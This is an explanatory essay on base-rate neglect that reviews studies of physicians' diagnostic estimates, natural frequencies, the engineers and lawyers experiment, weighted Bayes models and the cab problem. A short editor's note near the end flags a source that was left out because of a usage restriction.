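Eddy put the problem to about 100 physicians. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that 95 of every 100 gave an answer between 70% and 80%, about ten times too high. This well-known result came from an unsystematic sample, which Eddy described as "an informal group of approximately 100 physicians" (quoted in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*).

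Casscells and colleagues had published a simpler problem in 1978. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. The task was to estimate the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease, knowing nothing else about the person. Among 1,000 people there is one true case and about 50 false alarms, so the answer is about 2%. This assumes that the test detects every case, which the problem did not say. A less sensitive test would lower the answer. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave this answer and 45% said 95%.

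An answer of 95% can come from two different mistakes. Ignoring the base rate gives 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95%. So does the confusion of the inverse, if someone reasons that because the test is wrong for 5% of healthy people, a positive result must be right 95% of the time. In Eddy's problem, the two mistakes give different answers. Mandel calculates that ignoring the base rate there gives 89%, while mistaking the sensitivity for the predictive value gives 80%. The answers of 70% to 80% are closer to the result of the second mistake.

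### An inflated prior or a misread test

Both problems supply the base rate, but a doctor in a clinic has to estimate it. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) tested practitioners both with and without a given base rate. They surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in seven US states and Washington, DC. About nine in ten were physicians, and about half were still in residency, the supervised training after medical school.

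One question repeated the Casscells problem but added that the test detects every case. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. The other questions described patients without giving probabilities. One patient was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no specific risk factors. Practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result, and the researchers compared these estimates with ranges from the medical literature.

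Morgan and colleagues used each practitioner's answers to calculate an imputed likelihood ratio, the odds after the test divided by the odds before it. A doctor whose estimate rises from 5% to 50%, for example, goes from odds of 1:19 to 1:1, and has treated the test as if its likelihood ratio were 19. Calculating this ratio separates an error in the prior from an error in reading the test. In the table below, the first three rows give the survey's medians, with the published evidence in brackets. The last two rows use Bayes' rule to show the effect each error would have alone.

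| | Breast cancer, mammogram | Urinary infection, culture | Pneumonia, chest X-ray | Cardiac ischaemia, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (25–42%) | 10% (1–4.4%) |
| After a positive test | 50% (3–9%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 95% (46–65%) | 70% (2–11%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 44 (13–33) | 9 (9) | 4.8 (2.6) | 21 (2.0–2.7) |
| Practitioners' prior, correct likelihood ratio | 41–63% | 69% | 91% | 18–23% |
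| Correct prior, practitioners' likelihood ratio | 8–12% | 0–8% | 62–78% | 18–49% |

For breast cancer, the inflated prior is enough to explain the answer of 50%. A doctor who starts at 5% and reads the mammogram correctly should end up between 41% and 63%. With the correct prior, the typical practitioner's reading of the mammogram would have given 8% to 12%, not far above what the evidence supports. Even that reading may have been more accurate than its ratio of 44 suggests. That figure is the median of the individual ratios, but the two median answers, 5% and 50%, imply a ratio of 19, which is within the published range.

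The urine culture is a clearer case, because the median practitioner read it correctly and the whole error came from the prior. Part of that error may be a matter of definition, since the patient had bacteria in the urine without pain or difficulty urinating, and doctors have only gradually come to treat this as separate from an infection. With the stress test, which looks for poor blood supply to the heart during exercise, practitioners treated a weak test as a strong one, and this contributed more to their error than their prior did.

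Practitioners also misjudged negative mammograms. A negative result should divide the odds of cancer by at least four, but the median imputed ratio was 1.0, so the typical practitioner gave the same probability before and after the result.

Practitioners in the survey therefore neglected the base rate when the question stated it, but when they had to supply one themselves, their main error was getting it wrong. The order of the questions may have contributed to this difference, because in the clinical scenarios practitioners wrote down a prior just before they interpreted the test, which may have encouraged them to use it. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not normally think this way, and one participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine".

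Morgan and colleagues also suggest that the priors were high because many respondents were residents or academic physicians, who often see populations in which disease is more common. A prior learned from such patients would come from the wrong reference class for a healthy woman at an annual visit.

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The physicians' median prior for breast cancer was 10%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% based on the evidence, and their median estimate after a positive mammogram was 50%, compared with 2.5% to 8.7%. On the Casscells question the median was again 95%. The breast cancer answers imply a likelihood ratio of 9, below the published range of 13 to 33 in the American survey. With a prior of 10%, the published range would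 have given 59% to 79%, so the physicians if anything underestimated the strength of the test, and their overestimate of the probability of cancer came from the prior.

The Istanbul physicians' estimates were most accurate for COVID-19. Their median estimate of the probability of disease after a positive test was 99%, compared with the evidence-based figure of 95%. Ataç and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the up-to-date information that the Ministry of Health provided during the pandemic. But the physicians also could not have overestimated by more than five percentage points, because the correct answer was 95%.

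Some doctors are confident in their wrong answers. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026), 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students answered eight problems and rated how certain they were of each answer. On a breast cancer question with four options, 69% of the physicians chose a wrong one, little better than the 75% expected from guessing. Each answer scored between −4 and 4, positive if correct and negative if wrong, and further from zero the more certain the person was. The average was −0.55 for physicians and −0.83 for students, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents (−0.15 against −1.24), but there were only 19 of them and 11 residents.

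### Why counts shorten the calculation

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage rewrote Eddy's problem in natural frequencies, whole-number counts from a single sample. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. The question is how many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

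With counts, the answer is 8 / (8 + 95), which takes one addition and one division. With percentages, one must also subtract the base rate from 100% to find the share of women without cancer, then multiply each group's share by its rate of positive results before adding and dividing. The counts already reflect the base rate, with few true positives because few women have cancer, so the multiplications are unnecessary.

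Whole numbers have this advantage only when the group sizes reflect how common cancer is. It is correct that 80 of every 100 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 women without it have a positive mammogram, but the group sizes of 100 and 1,000 are unrelated to how common cancer is. Dividing 80 by the sum of 80 and 96 would therefore wrongly suggest that 45% of women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

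In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, the share of correct answers rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies. Hoffrage and colleagues describe a similar result with experienced physicians and a screening test for colon cancer. The correct answer was about 5%. Only 1 of 24 physicians came close when given percentages, while 16 of another 24 found the answer when given natural frequencies.

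The size of the benefit varies widely. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported in 1996 that 72% of their participants solved a natural-frequency version of the Casscells problem, but two later replication attempts found 51% and 31%. *Base-rate respect* (Barbey and Sloman, 2007) reports that success rates are higher in studies that pay participants and recruit them from selective universities. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found average success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people fail in either format.

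Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked for the reason in people's written calculations. They gave 180 German university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in percentages and another in natural frequencies. In 49% of the natural-frequency problems, students converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. They made the opposite conversion in only 18% of the percentage problems.

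When students received counts and calculated with them, 61% of their answers were correct, compared with 9% when they turned the counts into probabilities. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversions to habit, because German schools mostly teach probability calculations. But the students chose their own method, so the gap might exist because better students preferred counts. The students with the strongest mathematical training solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the others, but used counts about as often, which is evidence against this explanation.

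### Evolution or visible subsets

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help, but they disagree about why. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind evolved a specialised mechanism for reasoning about counts, because our ancestors learned from individual cases, not percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made a weaker claim, that the mind's procedures suit counts from experience and that counts make the calculation simpler. Barbey and Sloman defend a competing nested-sets account, which doesn't depend on evolutionary history. They argue that natural frequencies help because they show which groups are part of which. For example, the 8 women with cancer and a positive result are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000. If this account is right, any other presentation that makes these subsets clear should help too.

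Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested this in 2001 with French students. Their problem described a single person, who had 4 chances in 100 of having an infection. The test would be positive in 3 of those 4 chances, and in 12 of the 96 chances of not having the infection. When students were asked for the probability of infection after a positive test, 8% were correct. When they were asked first for the total chances of a positive test (15) and then for how many of those were chances of infection (3), 43% were correct. When the problem used counts of people instead of chances, the same rewording raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 58%. Rewording the question helped much more than replacing chances with people.

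Two other findings support the nested-sets account. When Girotto and Gonzalez used counts from separate samples, nobody found the answer. In a study by Sloman and colleagues, 48% of participants solved a problem stated in percentages when it came with a diagram of nested circles.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies in general. They also argued that the subsets and the simpler calculation had been part of their theory from the start, as *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) recounts. Their reply is fair, but it leaves the evolutionary claim with little to explain. If chances work nearly as well as counts of people, there is no need for a mechanism that accepts only counts. The effects of payment and selective universities also suggest deliberate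 reasoning more than an automatic process.

The length of the calculation also matters, regardless of how clear the subsets are. In another version of their problem, Girotto and Gonzalez stated how many uninfected people tested negative (84 of 96) instead of how many tested positive (12). The subsets were just as clear, but finding the false positives now took a subtraction, and the share of correct answers fell from 53% to 35%.

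### Teaching the calculation and the prior

People can learn to solve these problems. Fenwick and colleagues review a study in which Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer trained one group to put probabilities into Bayes' formula and others to draw grids or trees of natural frequencies. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 60% with the formula and to between 75% and 90% with frequencies. Five weeks later, the formula group's accuracy had fallen to about 20%, while the frequency groups' accuracy remained high. But when the researchers offered a reward for remembering the formula, accuracy stayed at about 70%, and some participants said they had practised.

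What students already know also affects which method works better. In a study of South Korean medical students, training with either natural frequencies or the formula led to about 86% correct answers. Natural frequencies helped beginners more, while students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. This is consistent with the habit that Weber and colleagues found in Germany.

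Practice alone may achieve much of what brief training does. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 British adults a series of screening problems in natural frequencies. One group saw plain text and received no feedback. A second saw the key numbers highlighted, and a third also watched an animation of the subsets. Both of these groups were told whether each answer was correct. Among participants who estimated positive predictive values, the plain-text group improved from 35% correct to 60%, and was still at 59% after 8 to 10 days. The other two groups did not do consistently better.

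Every group in this experiment practised, and the test reused the same four problems, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with them. However, participants who had practised estimating the predictive value of positive results did about as well when tested on negative results, and vice versa. This suggests that they had learned more than particular answers.

These exercises all state the base rate, so they cannot correct the inflated priors that doctors bring to real patients. Morgan and colleagues think those priors may be easier to improve than the calculation. They note that the practitioners' priors were most accurate for cardiac ischaemia, a disease for which doctors can use published risk calculators. This holds when the priors are compared as odds. The median prior odds were 2.4 times the top of the published range for ischaemia, 5.5 times for pneumonia, 17 times for breast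 cancer and 25 times for urinary infection. Four diseases are too few to show that the calculators made the difference, but it is plausible that they did, since they give a doctor a base rate counted among similar patients.

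## The engineers and lawyers experiment: do people use class frequencies?

The mammogram problem gives every number Bayes' rule needs, so people may answer it wrongly only because the calculation is hard. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people use a base rate when the evidence is a short description of a person and nobody expects an exact calculation. Their participants almost ignored the base rate. In later experiments, people usually gave it some weight, and how much depended on how they had learned it.

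### Thirty engineers or seventy

Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short sketch of each. They told another 86 people the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer. The researchers promised a bonus for answers close to those of experts.

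One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 with no interest in politics, who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Another described Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote Dick's sketch to give no clue to his profession. Finally, participants judged a randomly drawn man they knew nothing about.

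Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of Jack's sketch, but the comparison between the groups does not require it. If the ratio is R, the odds that Jack is an engineer are 70/30 × R in one group and 30/70 × R in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives

(70/30) / (30/70) = 49/9, or about 5.4

R cancels, so the odds in the two groups should differ by this factor for every sketch, as long as both groups interpret the sketch the same way. If the group told there were 30 engineers says 50%, the group told there were 70 should say 84%, and if the first says 80%, the second should say 96%.

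The actual averages over the five sketches were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. The difference was too consistent to be due to chance, but far smaller than Bayes' rule requires. For the man without a sketch, the median answers were 30% and 70%, the correct values. Dick's sketch should have left those answers unchanged, but the median was 50% in both groups. Some participants may have meant "I can't tell" by 50%, though they did not answer that way when they had no sketch.

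### Similarity in place of probability

Kahneman and Tversky explained these answers by representativeness, meaning that people judge how likely someone is to belong to a class by how closely the person resembles their stereotype of it. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with Steve, a shy man who might be a librarian or a farmer. The number of farmers in the population doesn't affect how much Steve resembles one, so a judgment based on resemblance leaves out the prior.

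Another experiment in the 1973 paper compared judgments of similarity with judgments of likelihood. Two groups read a description of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who liked order, puns and science fiction and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. The other, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two average rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between judged likelihood and a third group's estimates of each field's size was −0.65.

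More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to study computer science than humanities or education. By the third group's estimates, humanities and education had 20% of all graduate students and computer science 7%, so the sketch would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 3 to make the two equally likely. A good description might be that informative, but this one came from projective tests, which infer personality from responses to ambiguous material, and the psychology students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

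People who distrust the evidence should rely more on the prior. To test whether they do, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from a set of sketches were right 55% of the time, and another that they were right 27% of the time. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56% against 70%), but its rankings of the fields did not match their sizes any better. Participants did follow the base rates when they ranked the fields for a student they knew nothing about.

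Kahneman and Tversky thought the prior would still have some effect on people's judgments if it was extreme, or if the classes had no clear stereotypes, such as students who win a fellowship and students who don't.

### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

To measure how far people neglect the base rate, researchers add two weights to the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

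Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The weight b is the exponent w from the first section, and a value below 1 is base-rate neglect. A value of a below 1 means the person underweights the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism.

Suppose that a sketch has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of engineer, and that 30 of the 100 people are engineers. With natural logarithms, the evidence contributes 1.39 and the prior −0.85. The correct sum is 0.54, a probability of 63%. Someone with b = ½ counts only −0.42 for the prior and gets 0.96, or 72%. Other weights give these answers:

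| Weights | 30 engineers | 70 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 63% | 90% |
| a = 1, b = ½ (partial neglect) | 72% | 86% |
| a = 1, b = 0 (complete neglect) | 80% | 80% |
| a = ½, b = 1 (conservatism) | 46% | 82% |
| a = ½, b = ½ (both) | 57% | 75% |

In the engineers and lawyers experiment, the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of (49/9)^b, whatever the value of a. The averages of 50% and 55% correspond to a b of about 0.12. This figure is rough because averaging probabilities across people and sketches distorts the odds.

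Conservatism was the main finding of experiments on probability judgment in the 1960s, many of them by the psychologist Ward Edwards. In a typical problem, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say 70% to 80%. Since the bags are equally likely at the start, the log prior odds are zero and b has no effect. The answers imply that a is between about 0.25 and 0.4.

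A single answer is often not enough to identify the error. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that when people move too little from the prior, they may be overweighting the prior or underweighting the evidence. In the example, an answer of 46% could come from a = ½ and b = 1, or from a = 1 and b ≈ 1.8. Distinguishing these possibilities takes several problems in which the prior and the evidence vary separately.

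### Drawing a sketch from an urn

The base rate of 30 or 70 engineers applies to a sketch only if the sketch was chosen at random from the 100. Kahneman and Tversky said it was, but they had written sketches to fit stereotypes, so a suspicious participant might have doubted that the stated frequency was the right prior. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, therefore let participants see the random selection.

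They tested 97 students at the University of Constance with sketches of six people: Jack, Dick and four real engineers or lawyers described by close friends. Half the students only read that the sketches had been drawn at random. The others saw ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one and read the sketch on it. The draw was partly a trick, because every sheet in an urn carried the same sketch so that all students would judge the same six.

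| | Students who read about the draw | Students who drew a sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the 30% and 70% groups | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Difference for Dick | 1.2 points | 17.8 points |
| Difference without a sketch | 40.8 points | 41.3 points |
| Use of the base rate (0 = none, 1 = as Bayes' rule requires) | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The last row places the average answers on a scale between complete neglect and Bayes' rule. The scale is measured in percentage points, so it is not the same as the weight b. Seeing the draw nearly doubled the use of the base rate but did not eliminate neglect. Students who drew Dick's sketch from an urn with three engineers in ten still gave an average probability of 56%.

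The order of the sketches may also matter. Among students who only read about the draw, those who judged Dick first seemed to use the base rate, while those who had already read other sketches did not. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that a stereotyped sketch draws attention to hobbies and character, and that people keep attending to these in later sketches. But only four students in each group saw Dick first, so the pattern could be due to chance.

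Even the students who only read about the draw used the base rate about twice as much as the original participants. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to their study's use of less stereotyped sketches. If a sketch fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, Bayes' rule gives a 43% chance that the person is an engineer when the group has 30 engineers and 80% when it has 70, a difference of 37 points. If the sketch fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the answers should be 93% and 99%, only 6 points apart. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that people neglect the base rate when the sketches are extreme. This argument cannot explain the result for Dick, because the base rate has the largest effect when answers are near 50%.

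In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues used a problem familiar to German football fans. Participants learned how many of its 34 games a team had won in a season, and whether it was level, one goal ahead or one goal behind at half-time in a randomly chosen game. They then estimated the probability that the team won that game. If a one-goal lead has a likelihood ratio of 2, a team with that lead should have a 45% chance of winning if it won 10 games that season, and a 72% chance if it won 19. Participants' judgments were indistinguishable from the predictions of Bayes' rule. Familiarity is a plausible reason, because fans regularly revise their expectations of a team at half-time.

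### Using each person's own likelihoods

The engineers and lawyers problem has no single correct answer, because people disagree about how well a sketch fits each profession. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, solved this by first asking 80 students in Lisbon for their own likelihoods. A student might say that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers enjoy science fiction and writing code. The researchers then chose a base rate that made the correct answer 25%, 50% or 75% for that student. In this example, a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers makes it 25%.

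The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, so the students used the base rate. Individual answers were much less accurate, missing the correct probability by 20 percentage points on average. The mean answer was too high when the correct one was 25% and too low when it was 75%. Ferreira and colleagues take this to mean that the students gave the base rate too little weight, because the base rate usually opposed the description in the first case and supported it in the second. Students who were generally reluctant to give extreme answers would also produce this pattern.

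These base rates varied from problem to problem. Shavit points out that most demonstrations of base-rate neglect use low base rates, although Stengård, Juslin, Hahn and van den Berg tested a much wider range of problems in 2022. Some researchers have suggested that people use the base rate more when it changes from one problem to the next, but the evidence is mixed. An earlier experiment by Gigerenzer's group with two populations of engineers and lawyers found practically no effect.

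An average can also hide differences between people. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that answers to such problems tend to cluster at two extremes, with some people following only the description and others only the base rate. In the Constance experiment, about 40% of students reported comparing the sketch with their image of each profession and considering the base rate only if that comparison was inconclusive.

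People who combine the sketch with the base rate may add instead of multiplying. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, describes the common view that people adjust an estimate step by step, within the limits of working memory. Someone might start from the 80% that a sketch suggests and move a fifth of the way towards the base rate. With 30 engineers this gives 70%, and with 70 engineers 78%. This 8-point difference would be the same for every sketch, whereas under Bayes' rule the difference shrinks as the sketch provides stronger evidence.

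### When yesterday's posterior is today's prior

Representativeness cannot easily explain neglect when the prior and the evidence are the same kind of information. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) tested such a case with coloured beads in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. A computer chose at random between a mostly blue box and a mostly green one, and participants saw eight beads from the chosen box, one at a time. Before the first bead and after every bead, they estimated the probability that each box had been chosen. The majority colour made up 51%, 60% or 90% of the beads in a box. Participants started with $10 and could lose $5 if they were inaccurate.

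After each bead, the previous posterior becomes the new prior. A person with b below 1 therefore discounts the first bead again at every step, so the order of the beads affects their final probability. Suppose the boxes are 60% one colour, so each bead has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a person has a = 1 and b = 0.88. After four beads of each colour, the correct probability for the blue box is 50% in any order. This person gives it 37% if the four blue beads come first and 63% if the four green ones do.

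Neglect also limits how certain the person can become. Each new blue bead adds 0.41 to the log odds, but the person loses 12% of the existing total at every step. The gain and the loss balance at log odds of about 3.4, so even an endless run of blue beads would not raise the probability above 97%.

Ashinoff and colleagues found both patterns in their first study, with 151 participants. Final estimates were higher when the beads that favoured the correct box came late, and people changed their estimates less when a bead agreed with what they already believed. The fitted values of b were generally below 1, but more than nine in ten were above about 0.75, so neglect at a single step was mild for most people. A second study, which kept 116 participants, replicated the main results.

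The screen displayed all earlier beads, so forgetting them is an unlikely cause. Ashinoff and colleagues propose that people have only an imprecise sense of their own current belief, and so reasonably give it less weight. People with a lower b also gave more variable answers to identical sequences, which supports this proposal. This correlation across people does not show that imprecision causes neglect, but simulations suggested that careless answering would not have produced the low values of b.

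### Frequencies learned from cases

Participants in the engineers and lawyers experiment read the base rate in a sentence, but people outside the laboratory more often learn how common something is by encountering cases one at a time. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) had participants learn both the base rates and the likelihoods by classifying cases, and then asked them for posterior probabilities. The participants' estimates were well calibrated.

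People can be well calibrated after such training without applying Bayes' rule. Someone who has seen many cases with a sign can recall how many of them belonged to the class, much as with the natural frequencies in the mammogram problem. A stricter test uses a combination of signs that the person has never seen.

Douglas Medin and Stephen Edelson used this kind of test in 1988 and found the inverse base-rate effect. Their participants learned to diagnose fictitious diseases from symptoms, with feedback after each case. In a simplified version, a common disease occurs three times as often as a rare one. Patients with either disease have a shared symptom, and each disease also has one symptom of its own. After training, participants diagnose new patients:

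| Symptoms of the new patient | Diagnosis from the base rates | What people tend to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared symptom only | Common disease | Common disease |
| Both diseases' own symptoms | Common disease | Rare disease |

In the second case, the two symptoms point to different diseases. If they are equally strong evidence, their likelihood ratios cancel and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, 3 to 1 for the common disease. Yet people tend to choose the rare disease. Fitting that choice with the weighted formula would require a negative b, but the same people's choices imply a positive b when they see only the shared symptom, so no single weight on the prior can describe them.

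A well-known explanation is that class frequencies affect what people learn about the symptoms. People see the common disease more often, so they learn it first and associate it with both of its symptoms. When the rare disease appears, the shared symptom leads them to expect the common one, so they concentrate on the symptom that distinguishes the rare disease. They then treat that symptom as stronger evidence than the one that distinguishes the common disease, and choose the rare disease when the two appear together. In *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect*, O'Bryan, Worthy and colleagues suggest that people also choose the rare class partly because the new case looks unlike the common one they know well. On either account, people notice the class frequencies, which change how they weigh the evidence.

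### A second base rate to neglect

The experiments so far concern the base rate of the class. Shavit argues that people can also neglect the base rate of the cue, or how often the sign occurs. Bayes' rule in its probability form divides by this frequency, which was 26% in the file of 1,000 cases from the first section.

Shavit gives each correction its own weight. Apart from an overall scale factor, the judged strength of the link between a sign and class A is

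log P(sign | A) + b × log P(A) − c × log P(sign)

With b = c = 1, this is the logarithm of the posterior. A person with c below 1 does not fully correct for how common the sign is, and so overrates common signs. Suppose one sign occurs in 24 cases, 18 of them in class A, and another occurs in 8 cases, 6 of them in class A. Both have a predictive value of 75%, but the common sign seems three times as strong as the rare one with c = 0, and 1.7 times as strong with c = ½.

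Psychologists who study how people learn to predict outcomes from cues have known this pattern for decades as the cue-density effect. In a 2011 experiment by Vadillo, Musca, Blanco and Matute, which Shavit describes, the outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time. Yet people who saw the frequent cue gave higher predictions of the outcome. The effect did not appear when the researchers instead asked how strongly the cue caused the outcome.

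This error does not affect the odds form of Bayes' rule, because the frequency of the sign is the same for both classes and cancels. A choice between engineer and lawyer for a single sketch therefore gives no information about c. Shavit proposes an experiment in which people rate how likely an outcome is after each of several cues. The experiment would vary the frequency of the cue, the frequency of the outcome and the strength of the link between them. Varying only the two frequencies would not be enough, because a cue that is linked to an outcome becomes more common when the outcome does.

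Nobody has yet tested the central prediction that people's answers will require two different weights, one for each base rate. Existing results show that people overrate common cues, but random noise in their judgments might also produce this effect, even if they gave the cue's frequency no weight.

<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the findings of Stengård and colleagues (2022), which the brief asks for. The researcher's note on S6 says a tool refused the publisher's copy as "not to be used" and leaves it to you whether that covers the repository record too. I saw no decision, so I did not draw on S6; the one mention of the study rests on Shavit (S5). If you clear the record, its results belong under "Using each person's own likelihoods". -->

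## The cab problem: which frequency should be the prior?

In the engineers and lawyers experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told people that each sketch came from a random draw, which made the stated mix of professions a natural prior. Their 1972 cab problem gives a frequency but doesn't mention a random draw. Most people ignore this frequency too, and some philosophers think they are right to do so.

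Tversky and Kahneman (1981) give this version of the cab problem in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that they identify each colour correctly 80% of the time and mistake it for the other colour 20% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

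### From 15% to 41%

If the share of Blue cabs is the prior, the odds that the cab was Blue start at 15 to 85. The witness says "Blue" for 80% of Blue cabs and 20% of Green ones, so the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4:

15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17

Odds of 12 to 17 correspond to a probability of 12/29, or 41%. Among 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 17 of those Blue. The cab is therefore more likely to be Green, despite the testimony.

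*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports that 80% was both the median and the most common answer among 147 people who tried the problem in three studies. In Bar-Hillel's own group, 36% gave exactly this answer and only about 10% came near 41%. The typical answer still depended only on the witness when researchers reversed the order of the information, changed the base rate, or replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs".

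People do use the 15% when they have no other information. Almost everyone in Tversky and Kahneman's studies gave it as the answer when the problem left out the witness. Another group learned that a witness had named a colour, but not which one, and estimated the probability that the witness had said "Blue". They typically said 15% again. The correct answer is 29%, because in 100 accidents the witness would say "Blue" correctly 12 times and mistakenly 17 times.

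### Why accident figures count for more

Tversky and Kahneman then replaced the fleet sizes with accident figures. In this version the two companies are about the same size, but 85% of cab accidents involve Green cabs and 15% involve Blue ones. The median answer fell to 60%, though individual answers varied widely.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people infer a cause from the accident figures. If equal fleets have such unequal records, the Green drivers are probably reckless or incompetent, which makes any particular Green cab a more likely culprit. The size of a fleet gives no reason to infer this about its drivers. They call a base rate causal if it points to such a factor and incidental if it does not.

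Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which people judged whether a student had passed an exam. When the base rate was the share of the class that had passed, the judged probability was 34 percentage points higher with a high rate than with a low one. When the base rate came from a sample that an interviewer had deliberately selected to contain mostly passes or mostly failures, the difference was only 12 points. Tversky and Kahneman think the two base rates should have had roughly the same effect. That is true only if the student came from the interviewer's sample, since the sample's pass rate gives no information about anyone outside it.

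Bar-Hillel's explanation is broader. People rank information by how relevant it seems, let the more relevant item override the less relevant one, and combine two items only if they seem equally relevant. A causal link makes a base rate seem more relevant, but making the other evidence seem less relevant should also help. In one of Bar-Hillel's versions, nobody saw the cab's colour, but the victim heard an intercom, which 80% of the rarer cabs and 20% of the others have. In another, a fallible device points to one of two motors as the cause of a breakdown, and that motor caused 15% of past breakdowns. All four versions below have the same prior odds and likelihood ratio, so the standard answer to each is 41%:

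| Base rate | Other evidence | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cabs | Witness | 80% |
| Share of accidents | Witness | 60% |
| Share of cabs | Intercom | 48% |
| Share of breakdowns | Device | 40% |

Causality alone doesn't easily explain the intercom result, because people used the same incidental base rate that they ignored when there was a witness. The close match in the motor problem is partly luck, since Bar-Hillel tried five versions with the same structure and numbers, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%.

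Bar-Hillel did not ask participants how relevant they found each item, so the ranking is an inference from their answers. Don Lyon and Paul Slovic provided more direct evidence in a 1976 study. They asked people to choose among arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did, and half chose the argument for the witness alone.

A causal interpretation can also make people use a frequency they should ignore. Bar-Hillel told participants that 80% of adults remember dreaming, and that in nearly 70% of married couples either both spouses do or neither does. When asked about a woman who never remembers dreaming, participants typically gave a 70% chance that her husband doesn't either. But random pairing would produce 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, matching couples. The wife's dream recall therefore doesn't help predict her husband's, and the correct answer is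 20%.

### From the share of cabs to the share of accidents

Tversky and Kahneman give 41% as the answer whether the problem states shares of cabs or shares of accidents. This requires an assumption. A juror needs the probability that a cab in an accident like this one is Blue, which depends on both the number of cabs and how often each has such an accident:

prior odds of Blue = (Blue cabs / Green cabs) × (accident rate per Blue cab / accident rate per Green cab)

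The accident version supplies this whole product, while the original version supplies only the ratio of cabs. The two agree if the accident rates are equal. Otherwise, the original problem has a different answer:

| Accident rate of a Blue cab compared with a Green one | Prior for Blue | Posterior for Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 26% |
| Equal | 15% | 41% |
| Double | 26% | 59% |
| 5.7 times | 50% | 80% |

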